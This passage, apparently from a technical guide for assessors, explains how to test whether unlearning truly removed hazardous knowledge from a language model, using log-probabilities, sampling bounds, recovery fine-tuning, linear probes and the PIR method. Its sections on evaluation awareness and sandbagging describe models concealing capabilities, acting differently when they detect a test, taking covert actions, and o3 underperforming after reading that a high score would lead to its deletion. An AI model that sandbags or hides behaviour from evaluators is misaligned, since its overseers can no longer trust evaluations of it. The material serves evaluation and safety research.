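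Reisizadeh and colleagues found an extreme case of such damage. A model treated with NPO revealed nothing about hazardous biology, however many replies they sampled, because it produced gibberish. An assessor testing for tervane should therefore also ask about ordinary chemistry, such as what colour litmus turns in acid. If the model cannot answer such basic questions, its failure to answer questions about tervane is not evidence of careful removal.

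*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) uses adversarial and multilingual prompts and likewise finds that good results on plain questions are not enough to show that a model will resist attempts to recover the knowledge.

### What token probabilities add

Suppose the assessor asks 100 multiple-choice questions about the manual, each with four options, and the model replies "I don't know" to all of them. If the scoring treats each non-answer as a blind guess, the model gets 25 per cent, which is exactly chance. For the tervane question, though, the probabilities for the first token of the reply might look like this:

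| First token | Probability | Share among the four options |
|---|---|---|
| "I" (as in "I don't know") | 90% | – |
| A (green) | 2% | 20% |
| B (violet) | 6% | 60% |
| C (blue) | 1% | 10% |
| D (orange) | 1% | 10% |

The model refuses to answer, but it gives "violet" a clearly higher probability than the other options. Suppose the correct option has the highest probability in 70 of the 100 questions. Guessing would get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3, so 70 cannot plausibly be luck. The model has retained much of the manual, even though its written replies didn't show it.

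A score far below chance also suggests that the model retains the capability. If the correct option came top in only 5 of the 100 questions, the model would have to be identifying the right answers to avoid them. This could happen with sandbagging, and perhaps with NPO, which trains a model to give particular answers a low probability.

Log-probabilities also remove sampling noise. If the model starts one reply in a thousand with "violet", the assessor needs about 3,000 replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. A single query that returns log-probabilities gives that probability directly. For an answer several tokens long, the assessor supplies the answer and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. This covers only one wording, so "it goes purple" needs its own calculation. Charnock and colleagues note that such direct estimates let evaluators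 reach statistically significant results with fewer samples, which is useful when time is short. They do not remove the uncertainty that comes from using only 100 questions.

The assessor should ask for the log-probabilities of specific tokens, because a service that returns only the most likely tokens may leave out some of the answer options. Developers may resist, since outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture.

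Jang and colleagues used option probabilities to test whether RMU had removed knowledge or only stopped the model from answering in the required format. On the plain questions, the Zephyr model treated with RMU gave a bare letter, as the test required, less than 40 per cent of the time. The rest of its replies were something else, such as explanations or nonsense. If the knowledge remained, the correct letter should have had the highest probability of the four more often than chance. On the badly formatted answers it did so 25.2 per cent of the time, almost exactly chance. The ELM model nearly always gave a letter, and its probabilities agreed closely with its written answers. Jang and colleagues conclude that the probabilities were not meaningfully more informative than the replies.

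When the RMU model did give a letter, it was right about 39 per cent of the time. It may have kept some of the knowledge, or it may have given a letter mainly on the easier questions. The study had no reference model that could distinguish between these explanations.

The ELM results also show the method's main weakness. The ELM model scored 30.2 per cent by option probabilities on plain questions and 57.1 per cent with the filler in front. An assessor who read the probabilities only on the plain questions would have seen little sign that the model still held most of the knowledge.

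Logits show only what the last layer produced for one prompt. An earlier layer may contain something that points to "violet", but if the later layers do not pass it on, the four colours can be about equally likely, as they would be in a model that never saw the manual. To tell these two cases apart without finding the right prompt, the assessor has to look at the earlier layers or change the model.

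### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the assessor has the helpful-only model with its filters off, asks questions whose answers are too specific to guess, and gets no correct answer in 1,000 trials. The success rate may still be above zero. If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

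(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A hundred failures bound the rate at about 3 per cent, 1,000 at about 0.3 per cent and 10,000 at about 0.03 per cent.

If the true success rate were at the bound, an attacker who made as many attempts as the assessor would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At a tenth of the bound, the chance would still be about 26 per cent. The assessor therefore needs many more than 1,000 trials to be confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts will probably fail.

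The trials must also be independent. Asking 100 questions ten times each gives 1,000 replies, but if the model nearly always fails again on a question it has failed once, the assessor learns little more than from 100 trials. The upper bound on the share of questions the model would answer correctly is then closer to 3 per cent than to 0.3 per cent. Where answers can be guessed, even a model without the capability will get some right, so the assessor should compare the tested model's success rate with a reference model's on the same questions instead of expecting zero.

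The most serious limitation is that the bound applies only to prompts like those in the sample. Sampling ordinary biology questions would have missed the filler text that defeated ELM. Attackers also adapt, modifying prompts that nearly work. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. One language model rewrites the question, another scores how much of the answer leaks, and the best prompts go into the next round. On a small model trained with RMU to forget some of the fictitious authors in TOFU, 1,000 repeated draws without this feedback recovered 1.75 per cent of the answers. The adaptive search, with a budget of up to 4,220 prompts per question, recovered 16.5 per cent.

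These figures may overstate retained knowledge, because the model that writes the prompts knows the correct answer and could include hints in them. The main results also don't include a reference model that never learned the facts. An assessor who uses this kind of search should also run it on such a model, and count only the difference as evidence of retained knowledge.

Nor does sampling bound the risk from a hidden trigger, since the assessor will never type a string of twenty random characters by chance.

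### When the model can tell it is a test

The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use. **Evaluation awareness**, a model's ability to distinguish the two, gives some reason to doubt this.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations by asking each model a series of questions about them. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is chance. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. These scores measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they think of it unprompted or act on it.

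Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that a model's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence from queries. A deceptive model that recognised a test could behave well until its release, and an assessor who saw only its replies could not tell. In an experiment with o3, the rate of covert actions (misbehaviour that the model concealed) rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such reasoning. Both changes required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary queries do not allow.

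Apollo Research says that reading the reasoning is not enough either. Analysis of activations in Anthropic's Mythos Preview found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model stated such awareness at a rate of 0.8 per cent. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume that this awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box result. It asks for access to at least raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and models with reduced safeguards.

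*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

Whether awareness usually changes behaviour is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that voiced awareness had little causal effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks, and Aranguri and Bloom, who found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices awareness much more often than earlier models, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. This is only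 a correlation, and the kind of task may explain part of it.

Whether a model mentions being tested may also be the wrong thing to measure. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that learning about evaluations in training may make models behave more safely in tests, even when they never mention being tested.

Most of this research studies what models choose to do, and Apollo Research focuses on loss of control, whereas a removal claim is about what a model can do. Awareness of being tested threatens such a claim mainly because the model may sandbag. The model may also refuse more often, though using a helpful-only model should reduce this. The o3 chemistry test shows that a model can sandbag, but o3 had just read that a high score would lead to its deletion, so the test is weak evidence that a model is sandbagging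 whenever it fails a question about tervane. An assessor who can only query the model cannot rule out sandbagging, and should say so alongside any clean result.

Test awareness is much less of a problem when the model answers correctly. A model that recognises a test may withhold correct answers, but it cannot reliably supply specific facts that it never learned and cannot work out. If it answers "violet" and also gets the other 99 held-out compounds right, the claim that the knowledge is absent fails, whether or not the model recognised the test. Apollo Research accepts that black-box tests have been valuable as a preliminary assessment.

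Queries are also the only direct test of what users encounter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score taken without the classifiers describes a version of Fable 5 that the public cannot reach. A claim that the product withholds a capability should therefore be tested on the public product. Prompting also remains useful when deeper checks are available. Rybak and colleagues compared NPO with a simplified variant on hazardous biology questions. The two models scored similarly on plain questions and relearned the material at similar rates under fine-tuning, but the adaptive search succeeded on 60 per cent of questions for one and 33 per cent for the other.

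An assessor can reduce the problem by making test questions resemble ordinary use, such as by placing the tervane question in the middle of a long conversation about a laboratory report. The assessor can then check the disguise with queries alone, by mixing these transcripts with real ones and asking the model which are tests. If the model does no better than chance, awareness of being tested is a less likely explanation for its failures. But this relies on the model answering honestly, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether it does.

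## Checks that need a fine-tuning endpoint

An assessor who can fine-tune the model can run a recovery test, which does not require finding the one prompt that brings out "violet". The assessor trains the model on part of the manual, which may undo whatever hides the rest, and then asks plain questions to see what is left. Restrictions on the fine-tuning endpoint can make a suppressed capability look as if it has been removed.

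### How a recovery test works

The test proposed for the manual trains the model on 400 compounds and questions it on another 100, so that the training cannot reteach the answers. *BLADE* (2026), a paper on a new unlearning method, skips this precaution and retrains models on the same facts they were meant to forget. Both the new method and a rival method do badly, but a model that had never seen the facts would also learn them from this training.

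The two parts must be independent, but they need not be equal in size. For the manual, the assessor would:

1. Question the checkpoint from just before the unlearning about all 500, since a model cannot recover what it never knew.
2. Assign 400 compounds at random to training and 100, including tervane, to testing. If one compound gives away another's colour, both go on the same side.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the 400 and ask it about the 100.
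4. Repeat with more data, more steps, other learning rates (the size of each change to the weights) and a different 100 compounds held out.
5. Put the reference model and the earlier checkpoint through the same training.
6. Ask every trained model some ordinary chemistry, to check that it still works.

Step 3 assumes the developer applied the same unlearning to all 500 compounds. If the unlearning only hid the model's knowledge of them, training that brings back 400 will probably bring back many of the others. If it erased that knowledge, the model can only guess tervane's colour, because the 400 training pages contain nothing about it.

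The reference model is a check that the two parts are independent. Training teaches any model something, such as the format of the questions or that violet is the most common colour in the manual. The reference model's score shows how much this knowledge raises a model's score. The reference model should get as many attempts as the unlearned model, because the best of 20 attempts will be partly due to luck.

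### A worked example

Suppose the checkpoint from before the unlearning gets 70 per cent of the test questions right, and the extra training doesn't change this. The unlearned model gets 30 per cent. After training on the largest budget it reaches 64 per cent, while the reference model reaches 33 per cent. The share of the lost knowledge that came back is

(unlearned model after training − reference model after training) / (original model − reference model after training)

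which is (64 − 33)/(70 − 33), or about 84 per cent. The results at smaller budgets might look like this:

| Training examples | Unlearned model | Reference model | Original model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% | 70% | 9% |
| 10 | 47% | 28% | 70% | 45% |
| 100 | 58% | 31% | 70% | 69% |
| 2,000 | 64% | 33% | 70% | 84% |

Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model performs almost as poorly as the reference model on the removed capability. Fine-tuning on ten examples is enough to distinguish them, which contradicts the developer's claim that the unlearned model resists training.

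With 100 test questions, the difference between two of these scores has a standard error of about 7 points. A gap of 31 points is therefore clear evidence, but a gap of 5 would not be. Holding out each fifth of the compounds in turn would test all 500 and reduce the standard error.

### What recovery tests have found

The split between facts used for training and facts used for testing comes from *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), which defines removal strictly. If a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should not be predictably different from those it would have had if the date were 1949. Nobody can test this directly, so Deeb and Roger train the model on some of the forgotten facts and check whether it recovers others that cannot be inferred from them.

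The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and facts it had learned in its original training, including the dates of twentieth-century events. They tested three removal methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a term to protect other knowledge, and training on wrong answers. Only versions that lowered accuracy on other material by at most 5 per cent were considered. These models were then trained on 628 facts, with six learning rates and up to six passes through the data, and tested on another 157. For every method, accuracy on the test facts returned to at least 88 per cent of what the original model achieved after the same training.

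That figure is a plain ratio, with nothing subtracted for guessing. In the worked example, the plain ratio would be 64/70, or 91 per cent, and even the reference model would score 33/70, or 47 per cent. With the same baseline, a plain ratio of 88 per cent would correspond to a recovered share of about 77 per cent. The finding still holds after the correction, but an assessor who reports the plain ratio will overstate how much capability each model recovers.

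Deeb and Roger tested a model on facts it had never learned, which were randomly generated birth years for invented people. Its best score after training was 31.2 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Gradient ascent and training on wrong answers, unlike RMU, largely prevented recovery of the same birth years when the model had learned them by fine-tuning. With those two methods, the recovery ratio was under 35 per cent, so accuracy must also have been under 35 per cent, close to the score of the model that had never learned the facts.

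When testers add invented facts through fine-tuning, a reference model is easy to produce, but facts added this way also seem easier to remove. Successfully removing the contents of a manual that the developer added by fine-tuning would be weak evidence that the same method can remove chemistry the model learned in its original training.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, partly avoided the need for a reference model in another way. They trained on material with little or no connection to the forgotten knowledge, so the training was very unlikely to reteach that knowledge. They tested Zephyr-7B on the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, where the original model scored 64.4 per cent, and compared RMU and NPO with DPO, a form of refusal training.

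| Treatment | Before retraining | After 10 examples of general biology | After 5 examples of the forgotten material (best result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 47.4% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 57.3% |

Fine-tuning on a thousand general biology examples fully restored all three. Ten examples cannot contain the answers to hundreds of test questions, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. RMU was also easier to undo than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on. An assessor with no reference model could run this version of the test, but a failure to recover the knowledge would be weaker evidence of removal, since unrelated examples may not undo whatever hides it.

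*Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of training on small models that had unlearned facts about celebrities. They retrained each model on 10 or 30 per cent of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest, then separately retrained it on 1,000 ordinary instructions. The table gives the highest accuracy that Llama 3.2 3B reached on the forgotten facts, and SSIUU is the paper's own method.

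| Unlearning method | After 10% of the facts | After 30% of the facts | After ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| Gradient ascent with protection for other knowledge | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

All the models started from zero because the test included only questions that the unlearned model had got wrong. Each question had three options, so a model guessing at random would get about a third right. The high scores for gradient ascent and RMU are therefore real recovery. The scores in the last column and the small advantage of SSIUU over NPO are not clear evidence of anything. A reference model would have helped here too.

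Yang and colleagues argue that the usual methods leave the parts of the network that promote the right answer largely intact and strengthen other parts that suppress it. Further training disturbs this balance, and the answer returns. SSIUU adds a penalty that stops the suppressing influence from growing, so unlearning has to weaken the influence that promotes the answer. On invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, it did better than the other methods, but some of the text still came back. After retraining on a tenth of the material, the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones rose from 18 to 32 per cent, compared with 14 to 88 per cent for RMU.

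### Methods built to resist retraining

Some developers will say that they designed their unlearning to survive this kind of test. One earlier method, RepNoise, adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to make fine-tuning less effective. Deeb and Roger tried a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than usual, and eventually fine-tuned the protected model to the same accuracy as the fine-tuned original.

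Newer unlearning methods resist retraining better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few dominant directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations, and that ordinary unlearning mainly changes those. Retraining quickly reverses these changes, often by more than 90 per cent. The paper's method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the calculation so that unlearning has to act on the many minor ones.

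They tested it with the same split, training on 80 per cent of the facts and testing on 20. These are the results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, on which the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6 per cent:

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

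MCU alone did little for RMU. The best result came from combining it with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction, and CIR, which filters the dominant directions out of each weight update. General knowledge hardly fell, at 64.7 per cent against 65.1 for the original model, and biology accuracy after retraining was only 26.4 per cent.

These results are much stronger than those for RMU or NPO, and a model without the knowledge may score as high as 31.6 per cent. Deeb and Roger's control scored 31.2 per cent, although on different facts. The main results include no reference model, so it is hard to say whether a little knowledge remained or none.

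Resistance may also depend on the budget. Xiao and colleagues estimate that after *T* steps of retraining, the fraction of the change that has been reversed in direction *k* is roughly

1 − exp(−*c* × σₖ² × *T*)

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations in that direction and *c* is a constant. Suppose a certain number of steps reverses 95 per cent of the change in a dominant direction. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same training reverses about 3 per cent, and an attacker would need 100 times as many steps to reach 95. They also argue that the training signal in minor directions largely cancels out, so even unlimited training might not restore them reliably. Both arguments rest on a simplified, linear picture of training. An assessor should therefore report resistance only up to the largest budget tested, especially if the recovery curve is still rising there.

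Low recovery can also mean that unlearning damaged the whole model or barely changed it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, retrained Llama 3.1 8B after 11 unlearning methods and measured how much accuracy returned on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The model regained 27 points after unlearning with RMU and 30 after unlearning with a variant of RMU. With three other methods, it regained about one point or less because unlearning had damaged it so badly that it could no longer answer general questions either. With another three, it regained almost nothing because unlearning had barely changed it.

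A measure based only on the rise in accuracy, such as the one in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), would make all six look excellent. The formula in the worked example avoids this. A method that changed nothing would leave accuracy at 70 per cent, for a recovered share of 100 per cent. A wrecked model stuck at 25 per cent would get (25 − 33)/(70 − 33), or about −22 per cent. A clearly negative share means the model learned less than one starting from nothing, so the assessor should suspect damage.

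### When no clean split exists

Many dangerous capabilities are skills, and a skill doesn't divide into independent facts. Training a model on half of a programming course will make it better at the other half. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test does not cover this case, and they had to filter skill-based and overlapping questions out of WMDP before using it.

The assessor can then compare how quickly the model relearns the removed material with how quickly a reference model, trained without that material, learns it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison by retraining models on all the forgotten material and tracking how quickly their answers improved. Models treated with the paper's own method resisted relearning better than those treated with gradient ascent or NPO, but less well than the reference model. The assessor needs a reference model to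 interpret the result, because it shows how fast a model that never saw the material would learn it. Slow learning could also come from general damage or from a defence against fine-tuning, so the assessor should also time both models on a harmless new skill.

A split can also miss knowledge that the model still has. If the unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on 400 compounds might not bring back the other 100. Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case by making a model hide some invented birthdays while still giving others. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35 to 83 per cent, but they are unsure how well this applies to more natural forms of hiding.

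### Training compared with prompting

Queries alone may never expose a model that sandbags or waits for a trigger, but fine-tuning can. Researchers study this with password-locked models, which behave like weaker models unless the prompt contains a password. Because the researchers know the password, they can measure how much of the model's ability another elicitation method misses.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of a locked model's ability to write code or solve mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because each answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. Removal tests rely heavily on multiple choice, so although fine-tuning on ten examples undid RMU, a password-locked model could pass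 the same test with its full ability intact.

Training on demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many were used. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, worked only if the locked model sometimes produced answers good enough to reward. In a simplified task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning.

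The UK AI Security Institute and its partners then tested whether people could identify which models were sandbagging. In the main game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged by imitating a much smaller model. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to attract suspicion. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by prompting, reading transcripts and examining activations. It then had another 80 person-hours when it could train the models.

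Without training, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and thought only Cedar was fit to deploy. Its prompts ranged from solved examples to Bible verses, and some honest models improved more with them than Cedar did. With training, the team caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but still classified only two of the five correctly. It no longer caught Oak because it ran out of time to train on the one type of task where Oak sandbagged.

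| Method | Effect on the sandbagging models | Effect on honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Little for Cedar; 8 points for Oak on its sandbagged task | Gains as large as Cedar's, or larger |
| Training on one correct solution to the same kind of task | Full recovery for both, though for Oak only after the game | Sometimes about 10 points; often near-perfect scores at noughts and crosses |
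| Training on a different kind of task | Large gains for Cedar, none for Oak on its sandbagged task | 10 points for one model |
| Training to stop refusals | No gain | No gain |

Training was much better than prompting at bringing out hidden ability, but a higher score after training did not prove sandbagging. Noughts and crosses was an extreme case, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Training also overstated the extent of real sandbagging, raising Oak's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13.

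This is another reason to put a reference model through the same training. The blue team had one trusted model for comparison, a small, ordinary model that did not match the others. In a removal test, the reference model matches the tested model except for the missing knowledge, so its gain is a reasonable estimate of how much the training improves a model that is not hiding knowledge.

Oak's behaviour also affects how to choose the training facts. A model might hide its knowledge of only one chapter of the manual, and training on the other chapters might not recover it. The assessor should so draw both the training and the test compounds from every chapter, and report the results by chapter.

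Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Such a model could perform well on tasks that look like training and keep failing on others. If training recovers an ability, that is therefore good evidence that the model already had it, but a failure to recover it does not fully rule out sandbagging.

### What the endpoint must allow

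Ordinary fine-tuning services are for customising a product, and providers have good reasons to limit what customers can do with them. Each limit can make a suppressed capability appear removed.

| What the test needs | How a restriction can produce a false "removed" | What the assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training on all the assessor's data | Screening deletes examples about the manual, and the model trains on what is left | Place harmless planted facts inside the examples most likely to trigger screening, and ask for them afterwards |
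| Enough examples, steps and separate jobs | Training stops before the knowledge returns | Plot recovery against budget, and make no claim beyond the last point |
| Control of the learning rate and number of passes | The service never tries the settings that would work, as could have happened with RepNoise | Ask for a range of settings, including ones the service normally forbids |
| No hidden safety data | The provider adds examples of refusals, which suppress the manual again while the assessor's files bring it back | Ask for a run without them and a written record of everything in the training mix |
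| Training on correct answers | A service that offers only reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never says "violet" | Ask for supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the supplied answers |
| Unfiltered questions to the returned model | The knowledge returns, but an output filter blocks it | Ask for the filters to be off, and for log-probabilities |

Hidden safety data is the hardest of these to detect from outside. The model would still learn the planted facts, because the added refusals are unrelated to them, so the assessor would see a model that seemed to work normally and had learned everything except the manual.

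The assessor can check the test by fine-tuning a model known to still contain the manual through the same endpoint. The developer could make this model by training the checkpoint from before the unlearning to reveal the manual only when given a password. If the assessor's usual training files don't recover the manual without the password, the files or the endpoint are inadequate, and failure to recover it from the unlearned model isn't evidence that it was removed. If they do recover it, the test has met only a minimum standard, because other ways of hiding the manual may be harder to undo.

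A more basic shortcoming of commercial services is that they may not offer the model in question. OpenAI's self-serve platform, which is now closing, had a narrow choice of models, for example. A customer writing in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, notes that o4-mini accepted only reinforcement learning. OpenAI now provides developers with a guide for moving to GPT-6, but a recovery test on GPT-4.1 would not show whether GPT-6 had lost a capability.

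Models that customers have already fine-tuned will remain usable only until OpenAI retires the underlying model, according to a notice quoted in another forum thread, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. An assessor who relies on a public endpoint should save the training files, settings and full replies from every run, because the retrained model may no longer be available for testing if the developer later disputes the result.

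## Checks that need activations

In a recovery test, the assessor changes the model before questioning it. An assessor who can read activations can instead leave the model unchanged and look for "violet" in the numbers it computes while producing a reply. This can expose an answer that the model represents internally but does not output, though it can miss knowledge that a few training examples would bring back.

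### How a linear probe works

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. A **linear probe** is a small classifier that multiplies each number by a weight of its own and adds up the results. If *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of the probe's weights and *b* a constant, then

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

The assessor trains the probe on labelled examples and leaves the model unchanged. For the manual, the assessor could reuse the split from the recovery test. They would record the activations for every option in the questions on the 400 training compounds, train the probe to score the correct options higher, and test it on the other 100 compounds. If the probe picks the right colours for these far more often than chance, the information probably came from the model.

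As in a recovery test, some of a probe's success may come from its training. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) therefore treats a probe's accuracy as a lower bound on what the activations contain only after comparing it with a null, the accuracy expected when there is nothing to find. The null can be high. In experiments on image classifiers in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), a probe reached substantial accuracy on the images to be forgotten even when the model had never seen them, because features the model had learned from other images also helped to distinguish these. For a removal claim, the natural null is the accuracy of the same probe on a reference model.

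Activations also depend on the prompt. Jang and colleagues trained probes at different layers of Zephyr-7B and found no meaningful knowledge of hazardous biology after RMU. After ELM, the unlearning method that filler text had defeated, adding the same filler to the questions raised the accuracy of both the probes and the replies. An assessor who runs probes only on the plain questions can therefore miss knowledge for the same reason as one who reads only the replies.

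### Probe of Internal Recognition

Police can test whether a suspect knows an unpublished detail of a crime by mixing it with plausible alternatives and measuring which one produces the strongest reaction. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts this procedure, the Concealed Information Test, to a model's activations. The method, Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), works as follows:

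1. Give the model a question with its answer options, and record the activations at the last token of each option, at one layer.
2. Do this for a set of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, subtract the average activations of the wrong options from those of the correct option.
3. Average these differences over all *N* questions to get the recognition direction:

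   *w* = (1/*N*) × Σ [*x*(correct option) − average *x*(wrong options)]

4. For a new question, score each option by multiplying its activations by *w*, number by number, and adding up: *r* = *x* · *w*. The option with the highest score is the one the model recognises.
5. Compare that option with the model's reply. The gap is *D* = (highest *r*) − (*r* of the option the model chose).

Suppose a layer has only two activations per token, and the assessor uses two ordinary chemistry questions. In the first, the correct option has activations (5, 2) and the wrong ones average (2, 1), a difference of (3, 1). In the second, the difference is (1, −1). The average of the two differences is *w* = (2, 0). For tervane, the activations are (1, 3) for green, (4, 1) for violet, (2, 2) for blue and (1, 0) for orange, and their dot products with *w* give scores of 2, 8, 4 and 2. Violet scores highest, so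 it counts as the recognised option. If the model replied "green", *D* is 8 − 2 = 6. If the model had no information about tervane, all four scores would be similar and *D* would be small whatever the reply.

The assessor does not need the manual to find *w*. Dingeto fitted the direction on general knowledge and used it to detect knowledge of hazardous questions from the WMDP benchmark with 80.3 per cent accuracy. Fitting on the hazardous questions and testing on general knowledge gave 81.5 per cent. The assessor should therefore be able to fit *w* on ordinary chemistry and use it to test for knowledge of the manual.

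Dingeto first tested PIR on eight models from five families, after instructing them to answer contrary to what they knew. PIR identified the concealed answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the model. On questions whose answers the models did not know, its accuracy was only 0.28 to 0.40, where chance is 0.25. The direction also seems to influence which option a model chooses. When Dingeto added it to the activations of a wrong option, Gemma 2 9B chose that option 18.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions.

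Recognising a hidden answer is easier than proving that a wrong reply hides one. Dingeto measured how well *D* distinguishes between answers that a model conceals and answers that it doesn't know, using **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen concealed answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. If two concealed answers score 6 and 3, and two unknown ones score 4 and 1, the concealed answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

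| Model | Activations | Outputs only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to sandbag unless it sees a trigger | 0.72 | 0.65 | – |
| Password-locked Gemma 2 9B | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Circuit-broken Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Circuit-breaking is a form of safety training that redirects a model's activations on unwanted topics. Output features worked nearly as well as activations on the password-locked model and slightly better on the circuit-broken one, because both models gave their wrong answers with low confidence. Dingeto calls the output features black-box, but some of them, such as the spread of probabilities over the answer options, require log-probabilities. An assessor who already has log-probabilities may gain only a few points from activations.

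The gain is larger when a model conceals what it knows by giving confident wrong answers. In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, the AUROC of the output features fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the model became more confident in its wrong answers, while PIR stayed near 0.95. That test covered only one model, which was instructed to deceive, so the advantage may be larger or smaller in other models.

Unlearning gave a very different result from concealment. After RMU, recognition of hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions it had never been able to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, recognition of biology fell from 0.85 to 0.36 after RMU and 0.38 after NPO, against the same baseline of 0.35. Recognition fell less completely in Zephyr-7B, from 0.91 to 0.46 and 0.51. Removing only cybersecurity from Gemma also lowered recognition of biology, from 0.91 to 0.68, and of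 chemistry, from 0.76 to 0.51, so the unlearning also damaged knowledge it did not target.

Dingeto treats a drop to the level of unknown questions as evidence that the knowledge is gone, not only withheld from the output.

### The conflict with recovery tests

For RMU, failing to read knowledge from a model's activations does not reliably show that the knowledge is gone. Łucki and colleagues examined an RMU-treated Zephyr-7B with the **logit lens**, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer, as though that layer were the last. Even at the best layer, this gave the correct option for only 31.8 per cent of hazardous biology questions, compared with 66.2 per cent in the original model. Yet brief fine-tuning restored almost all of the lost accuracy.

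Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, found the same conflict with a method closely related to RMU, which also pushes activations towards a random direction. The logit lens scored 26.8 per cent, about what the unlearned model scored without it. After fine-tuning on five examples of the forgotten material, the model reached 59.0 per cent, compared with 63.9 per cent for the original model.

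The likely reason is that RMU's noise keeps the later layers from computing "violet", so a probe has nothing to detect. But the weights that would have computed it may be largely intact, and a little training that stops the noise lets them work again. A claim of training resistance or absence is about what the model's weights could still do, which can't be read from activations that record only what it computes for one prompt.

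Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it while the weights stay fixed, and does not dispute that fine-tuning can bring it back. This is prompt resistance, the second of the four removal claims, so a developer who cited the result as proof of absence would be overstating it.

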